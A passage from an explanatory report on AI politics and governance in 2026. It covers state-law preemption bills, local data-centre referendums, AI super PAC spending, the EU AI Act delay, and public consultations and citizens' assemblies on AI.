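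The third attempt, Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, was narrower. Its three-year ban would apply only to state laws on developing AI models, leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum. His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, urging her to oppose a ban on state laws.

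By early December 2026 Congress had not passed preemption of state AI laws, even though Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House throughout. Public opinion is consistent with this result, but divisions inside the Republican Party explain it more directly. Republican governors want to keep their powers, and social conservatives, including those at the Institute for Family Studies, distrust AI companies. Because the party's majorities were so narrow, its leaders needed the support of both groups.

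### Forty of 41 local votes

On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local contests about data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, gives the breakdown:

- Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them.
- They rejected 13 proposals that would have supported data centres or made them easier to build.
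- The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected an extra review requirement for industrial developments, including data centres.

Opponents won some contests with a "yes" vote and others with a "no" vote, so a habit of approving ballot measures cannot fully explain the results.

The data centre measures varied widely in strength. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, while four more banned only those that use over 25 megawatts. Several of the Illinois measures were advisory. One Wisconsin community will now require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million, which is closer to prior authorisation than any rule that applies to AI models.

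In March, Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* listed at least five local measures on data centres planned for the year. In April, the Milwaukee suburb of Port Washington approved limits on future data centres by about two to one, in what Katzenberger (2026) called the nation's first anti-data-center referendum. In June, Monterey Park in California banned data centres by 86% to 14%, according to *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) from the planning newsletter CP&DR.

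**Where the votes took place.** The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, and fewer than one in 900 voted on data centres that day. Those that did were not a random sample, because opponents often have to collect signatures to force a vote, and they are most likely to try where a developer's proposal has already angered the neighbours. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes one campaign that needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of the people who had voted in the last election for governor. It submitted 1,529. If all were valid, the campaign had signatures equal to nearly half of that turnout before any campaigning for the referendum itself.

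The count also leaves out places where officials or developers gave in early. In Mason, Michigan, opponents submitted 700 signatures against a data-centre ordinance they considered too weak, and the city council repealed it by four votes to two instead of holding a referendum. In Monterey Park, the developer had withdrawn in March and nobody formally campaigned against the ban, according to Governing magazine. The ban's 86% victory is therefore weaker evidence of how a contested vote would turn out.

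Still, in Ohio at least, the places that voted may not have been unusual. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists five Ohio measures that a campaigner said had passed with around 70% or more. In a statewide poll by Bowling Green State University in October, 71% favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres. A temporary ban is easier to support than a permanent one, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they make it hard to argue that opposition is confined to a few towns facing construction.

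Public opinion explains these results better than lobbying or party strategy, because voters made the decisions themselves. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on data centres.

However, the voters were rejecting data centres, often for local reasons. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid pace of construction. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility bills and pollution. Someone can vote against a noisy data centre and still use ChatGPT. Persily thinks wider fears about AI also affect how people see data centres, and members of one pollster's focus groups called them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works".

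A local ban is a democratic decision about noise and water use within the town's borders. It has little effect on whether anyone builds superintelligence, since a company that cannot build in Granville can try the next county.

### The 1% who voted on AI

Brent Buchanan, the pollster who ran those focus groups, also surveyed voters after the election through his Republican firm, Cygnal. Only 1% said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

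These findings are consistent. A local measure covers only data centres, so voters who dislike them can vote against them without compromising on other issues. A candidate also has positions on abortion, taxes and immigration, so someone who would ban data centres may still vote for a senator who supports them.

Like Navigator's list of issues, the 1% figure probably misses some of AI's influence, because campaigns often blamed data centres for high electricity bills. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, linked data centres to the cost of living. In Georgia, anger over bills helped Democrats win two seats on the state's utility commission in 2025, and a third seat in November 2026 gave them control for the first time since 1996, according to Ruddock. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the issue of data centres helped the party in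 three states in 2025, including Georgia.

But Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026, including places where nobody had proposed a data centre. Ruddock, who sympathises with the opponents, accepts that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race and says voters also cared about grocery prices, corruption and immigration raids. To isolate the effect of data centres, researchers could compare counties where a company planned one with similar counties where nobody did. If the vote share of Republicans who supported data centres fell further in the first group, the issue probably lost them votes.

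### What the AI industry's money bought

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Of the two rival networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard, while Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

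The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote his state's law on frontier models and ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Together, this was about two-fifths of what the two networks had spent on primaries by the end of October, according to figures in Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

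Bores finished second. The AI money on his side was nearly double the amount against him, so industry spending does not easily explain his defeat. It is also unclear whether voters rejected his views on AI, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, for whom he had once worked, and such local loyalties may have mattered more than either network in a crowded field.

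The attack on Bores could still have deterred other lawmakers from regulating AI. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports his warning that the spending would have this effect. Election results would not show whether a legislator in another state quietly dropped a bill after reading about the $8.1 million. Leading the Future says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

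After the primary, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge reports that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The people Sledge interviewed think the companies had realised how unpopular AI was. The networks may also have been copying the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto super PACs give modest sums to candidates who are going to win anyway, which rewards allies and makes the industry look powerful. Fairshake, the largest, advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

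Crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the 12 competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the election, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The close general-election race on which the AI industry spent the most was the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

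The nickname may have helped, but party explains the overall results better than AI does. Most Republicans in the closest races lost, regardless of which network had supported them. In Florida's 25th district, Public First spent about $857,000 on Scott Singer, a Republican, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. A voter trying to punish the opponents of AI regulation would have chosen Singer.

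Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million left, and even when the industry loses elections, it keeps the lobbyists and expertise that matter most in Culpepper's theory.

### Two governors who became more sceptical

Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, according to Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser quoted by Mills. Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

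With one defeat and one victory, their results do not show whether scepticism wins votes, but the shifts are more useful as evidence of what the governors expected voters to do. Politicians often change position before an election to keep an issue from hurting them, so opinion can affect policy even if hardly anyone bases their vote on that issue. In Texas, Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had urged him to halt data centre construction until the legislature could meet, so party competition probably made the pressure harder to ignore.

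Mamo read the governors' moves as a response to public resistance but admitted that he had not seen their private polls. Without those polls, or advisers' notes from the time, other explanations are possible, such as governors becoming worried about the electricity grid after talking to engineers.

Governors-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia and Hannah Pingree of Maine have called for pauses in data centre construction. Whether they impose these pauses in 2027 will show their responsiveness to voters better than their campaign speeches do, especially if companies offer jobs and tax revenue in return for permission to build. Mamo warned against treating the local results as a national mandate, because some parts of the country want the economic development.

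### Congress and its unpassed bills

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan drew from their draft in July, would require transparency reports and audits, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By then, more than a week had passed since Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic received heavy news coverage.

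*AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported on 15 September that no vote on regulating AI was expected soon. The next day, the House passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need, though the regulators could decide against it.

Public opinion may explain why the House took up data centres, since voters could see the effect on their energy bills. But it does not explain why stronger AI bills got no vote, because most voters in both parties wanted more regulation. Party leadership is the most direct explanation. Speaker Mike Johnson controlled the timetable and believed that companies could regulate themselves, while Democrats expected to have more power in January. Lobbyists may well have encouraged the delay, but Johnson already agreed with them and needed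 little persuading.

By early December none of the main federal proposals on frontier AI had become law. They face different obstacles in 2027:

- **The FRONTIER Act** has sponsors in both parties, but they will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it by early January.
- **A select committee on AI** would be the easiest to create, because the House can set one up without the Senate or the president. It could summon executives and publish what it learned. Unless the House gave it the power to write legislation, other committees would still have to produce any bill.
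- **A pause on advanced AI**, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want, would need far more support than the other two. Polls suggest that more Americans want to slow AI development than to stop it.

Democrats will control both chambers, but Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. A popular AI bill could therefore fail even if every Democrat voted for it. Democrats might also want a veto to campaign on in 2028. If they send Trump a bill he has promised to reject and ignore a weaker one he would sign, party strategy will be the more likely explanation.

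Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the election and treats this as a response to the new political landscape. That would be a striking reaction to an election in which 1% of voters said they were voting on AI. The fall may have had more to do with investors' worries about taxes or overpriced shares.

### Europe's delay

The European Union's main AI decision of the period went against public opinion, which weakens the case that opinion drives AI policy outside the United States. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The proposal would delay rules for uses such as sorting job applications from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to as late as August 2028.

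Europeans had not been asking for looser rules. In a Eurobarometer survey that the Commission published in February 2025, 84% said that AI in the workplace needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, a month after the proposal, also found that Germans put safety ahead of innovation.

In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause on the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The rules for general-purpose models still took effect on schedule in August 2025. The EU later delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by a year for products.

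Lobbying therefore explains the delay better than public opinion does, but other factors also favoured delay. The technical standards were late, so companies would have had to obey rules without knowing exactly how. European leaders were worried about falling behind America and China, and the Trump administration was attacking EU technology laws. Any of these might have led the Commission to propose some delay even without a letter from chief executives. More than 100 civil society groups objected, but the outcry was nothing like the one that followed Snowden's leaks. The timetable for high-risk systems is also the kind of technical subject on which Culpepper expects business to do well.

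The delay may also conflict less with public opinion than it appears to. People who want AI carefully managed could reasonably accept a 16-month delay if it produced rules that companies could follow. Eurobarometer's interviewers could not ask about that trade-off because they finished more than a year before the Commission proposed the delay.

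## Public consultations and deliberative forums on AI

Governments and AI companies have asked the public about AI through open consultations and deliberative forums as well as polls. In every case described here, the organiser kept the final decision.

### Calls for comment in Australia, the United States and Colombia

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three governments that invited comments on AI in 2023 and 2024. Australia asked how to support responsible AI, and Colombia asked about a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically. In the United States, the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, asked about models whose weights anyone can download.

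| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Nine weeks | Five weeks | Nine days |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Responses per million people | 19 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| Change that officials linked to the comments | A temporary expert group | None | Unspecified improvements |

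Self-selection is a bigger problem than the low numbers. A random sample of 510 Australians would measure national opinion to within about four percentage points, but these respondents chose to take part, and they had to hear about the consultation first. The NTIA publicised its request mainly through speeches at Washington think tanks and a notice in the government's official journal, and it asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find.

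Australia made a greater effort to consult the public, holding a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables. The Robodebt scandal may also have helped. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an automated system that had unlawfully demanded repayments from people on welfare.

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments and used the relevant ones, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. The NTIA's report mentioned the consultation but did not show how it had affected the conclusions. Australia published a response that linked specific concerns to specific actions, including the expert group, which worked until September 2024.

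Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, which seems a little harsh on Australia. In the United States, the NTIA advised against restricting open models for the time being. The anonymous commenters, a quarter of the total, had strongly urged something similar, but the agency gave outsiders no way to tell whether the comments had influenced its advice.

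### How a deliberative forum works

In spring 2026, Snohomish County, which lies north of Seattle and has more than 870,000 people, held what its organisers believe was the first American civic assembly on AI. The county council had voted 3–1 to support it, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). The assembly followed the usual steps of a deliberative forum:

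1. Somebody writes the remit, the question that members have to answer. Two council members, a Republican and a Democrat, suggested asking how the county government should use AI.
2. Organisers invite people at random. The nonprofit Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social services and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*.
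3. A computer draws a group from the volunteers that resembles the population in age, gender and other traits. Members received $500 each, and childcare was available.
4. Members question experts. The speakers included university professors, AI executives and a former prime minister of Norway.
5. Small groups draft proposals and criticise each other's. One group wanted the county to stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit closer to 5%.
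6. Members vote. In Snohomish they voted anonymously on their phones, and a proposal needed 80% support to pass.

The National Civic League reports 40 members, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29. They passed 35 recommendations, including that humans make all final decisions, that staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and that an independent board oversee the county's AI systems.

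A proposal that the county should not use AI to replace whole departments or types of job received 79% of the vote, short of the 80% it needed to pass. If all 29 members voted, it failed by one vote. The final report still listed proposals with between 50% and 80% as having "broad support", so the council could see how close the vote was.

Some members changed their minds. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI at all but came to see its value for translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, arrived wanting the county to make the most of AI and left thinking more about its social effects. These are two people's recollections, and identical questionnaires before and after the assembly would be better evidence of whether the whole group's views had changed.

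The council had promised to receive and respond to the recommendations, but not to adopt them. Jared Mead, one of the council members who proposed the subject, said the council probably could not adopt them all but that he would be disappointed if it filed them away (Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*). Assembly members presented their report on 8 July, and the council formally recognised their work (Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). By early December there was no report of a vote to put the recommendations into law.

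The council acted much faster on a subject that the assembly had mostly not covered. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators were "very dismissive" when members raised the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers agreed to print them in an appendix. In late June, about two weeks before it received the report, the council paused data centre development for at least six months (Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). Given this timing, the report is unlikely to have caused the pause, and wider opposition to data centres probably influenced the council more than the assembly did.

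### Trials run by AI companies

**OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI.** In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to test ways of asking the public how AI should behave. OpenAI reported that many teams found people's opinions changed often, even from day to day. The company did not promise to follow what the public told the teams. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people on how its models should behave and changed some of its rules as a result, but the company decided which changes to accept.

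**Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI.** Also in 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants used a website and did not meet each other or hear from experts, and nobody measured whether their opinions changed. Anthropic trained a research model on the resulting principles, and in some areas it was less biased than a model trained on the company's own principles. Anthropic later used one of the participants' principles to train a model it released.

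In 2022 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a Community Forum in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Two later forums on generative AI had more than 1,000 participants each. Stanford surveyed people before and after they deliberated, and opinions shifted on several questions. After the 2023 forum, most participants thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew. Meta would probably have welcomed that view anyway, so if the company acted on it, that would be weak evidence of the forum's influence.

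| Trial | Who chose the question | Participants | Did opinions move? | Did the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County | Two council members | 29 | Some members say theirs did | No, but the council promised a response |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Varied among ten teams | Many teams said so | No |
| Anthropic | Anthropic and its partner | About 1,000 | Not measured | No |
| Meta | Meta | Nearly 6,500, then over 1,000 twice | Yes, on some questions | No |

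### Grading Anthropic's trial

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for measuring how much power an organisation has handed over. Their "Democracy Levels" run from L0, where the organisation decides everything alone, to L5, where a democratic system also decides when and how to consult people. They place Anthropic's trial at L1. Their definitions of the levels show why it goes no higher:

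| Level | What the public process has to do | Did Anthropic's trial do it? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Inform the organisation's decision | Yes. The public's principles shaped a research model. |
| L2 | Produce a finished decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it under rules set beforehand | No. Anthropic merged and reworded statements without having set such rules. |
| L3 | Produce a decision that the organisation cannot veto | No. Anthropic had not committed itself to adopting the result. |
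| L4 | Start automatically when some condition is met, such as the release of a new model | No. Anthropic wrote a new constitution in January 2026 without repeating the exercise. |
| L5 | Decide when and how to hold such processes | No. Anthropic decided this. |

Anthropic could have reached L3 with the same participants and website by promising to use whatever the participants produced. That might have been a mistake, because one of the public's statements was "AI should be more convenient", which gives engineers little guidance. Ovadya and colleagues also assess the quality of a process, including whether participants are representative and well informed and have time to deliberate. They warn that giving more power to a poor process can bind an organisation to a bad decision.

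A high level does not make a body democratic either. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 on individual posts because its rulings on them are binding, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The subject also matters, since a company could hold an L3 forum on its chatbot's tone and still decide alone whether to build superintelligence.

Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing power is strongest when a decision greatly affects outsiders who cannot reasonably opt out. Building superintelligence fits that description better than almost anything else a company might do, yet none of the four trials included a question about it.

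### Are these forums better evidence than polls?

Supporters argue that a forum shows what people think once they understand a subject, which an ordinary poll cannot do. Californians polled on SB 1047 could only react to the pollster's description of the bill. Members of a forum can ask what a proposal means, hear objections to it and write a better one.

An AI executive who spoke in Snohomish was struck by how much the members' questions differed from those he usually hears from officials. According to Mehr Demokratie, the members wanted to know what happens to their data if another company buys the supplier, and whether they would ever learn that an algorithm had influenced a decision about them.

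Selection by lot also brings in people who would never attend a council meeting. Mackey Guenther, a facilitator in Snohomish who used to collect public comments for a nearby city, told KNKX that older, retired homeowners are often overrepresented in traditional consultations. The lottery could choose only from people who had answered the letter, so some self-selection remained, but payment and childcare made it easier for busy people to accept.

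Forums are a poor way to measure how many people hold a view. Even a random sample of 29 people has a margin of error of about 18 points. Meta's forums were large enough to avoid this problem, but after hours of learning about AI, their participants, like Snohomish's, were no longer typical of the public. Their conclusions are better evidence of what an informed public would accept than of what voters currently want, and a council member facing re-election may care more about current opinion.

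Rose (2026), who worked on Meta's forums, makes a broader case for public input in *Toward Representative AI Governance*. He wants the public to set values and priorities and experts to work out how to apply them. He also argues that consultation rebuilds trust, citing a finding by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, that trust there rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after the country adopted new ways of consulting citizens. But Taiwan also changed its ruling party in those years and handled the first months of the pandemic unusually well, so consultation may deserve only a small part of the credit.

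### Participation for show

Critics say that organisers choose the question, keep the power and then take credit for listening. The organisers of all four trials did the first two. In Snohomish, members learned that the county was already using AI, including to assist its emergency operators, and one asked why they were there. Jillian Youngblood, who runs Civic Genius, defends the fixed remit because the council needed guidance on a specific question. This is reasonable, and an assembly that discussed everything would probably have produced vaguer advice. But a fixed remit gives whoever writes it a great deal of control.

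AI companies also influence the field by funding research. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* says that ideas about citizens' assemblies have inspired AI labs to fund work on AI and democracy. Researchers who depend on those grants may find it easier to study how to consult people about a chatbot than how to stop a company from releasing one.

The head of the organisation that worked with Anthropic concedes in *AI + Democracy* (Siddarth, 2025) that public input, while helpful for revealing conflicting values, is "actually not that helpful for constraints on power". Companies and governments ask for it voluntarily, so they can ignore it.

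In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people from 69 countries, 48.7% said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was the belief that their view would not change anything. The respondents came from an online panel, and two-thirds were under 35, so the exact figure may not hold worldwide.

Advisory forums can still matter if another institution has to act on their recommendations. In 2017 an Irish citizens' assembly of 99 members, which had only advisory power, recommended much wider access to abortion. The constitution required a binding referendum to lift the ban, and 66% of voters approved the change in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention, also advisory, "without filter", but he then rejected some of them, and parliament weakened others.

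### A global deliberation run by AI companies

In August 2026, Landemore proposed that AI companies use their chatbots to consult people worldwide about what AI is for, what it should never do and who should govern it. She suggested three stages:

1. Within months, chatbots would collect people's views and draft a short global constitution for AI, recording where regions disagree.
2. People would then discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
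3. If time allowed, local and national assemblies would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could change or replace the draft.

The first stage is technically plausible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries within a week. But Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, and chatbot users are unrepresentative, as Landemore admits.

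Landemore also acknowledges that AI systems might distort what people tell them. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any country surveyed. Landemore thinks that several models arguing with each other would leave a better record than one model would, but a few companies would still control them all.

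The public may not want AI to play this role. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, about half of respondents liked the idea of an AI that helps them understand community issues but leaves the decisions to them. Only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on common ground identified by AI.

Landemore does not expect the constitution to be legally enforceable. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate but which gives their critics a standard to cite. A company that ignored a constitution it had helped write might be embarrassed, but it could keep developing AI.

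By late September, Landemore was arguing for an assembly independent of both AI companies and governments. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she and Audrey Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will chase a hare instead, because a small meal is better than none. Landemore and Tang think AI companies and governments would prefer a shared slowdown if they trusted their rivals to keep to it. Outside evaluators could check what each company is doing, but rivals may not believe evaluators whom the companies invited. Landemore and Tang therefore want a witness that every side finds credible.

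An assembly might be more credible than a company's own evaluators, but its members would still depend on experts to tell them what is happening inside a data centre. The plan also assumes that everyone would rather slow down together than win alone. A company or government that expected to win and to control what it built would have a reason to keep racing even if it trusted all its rivals to stop.
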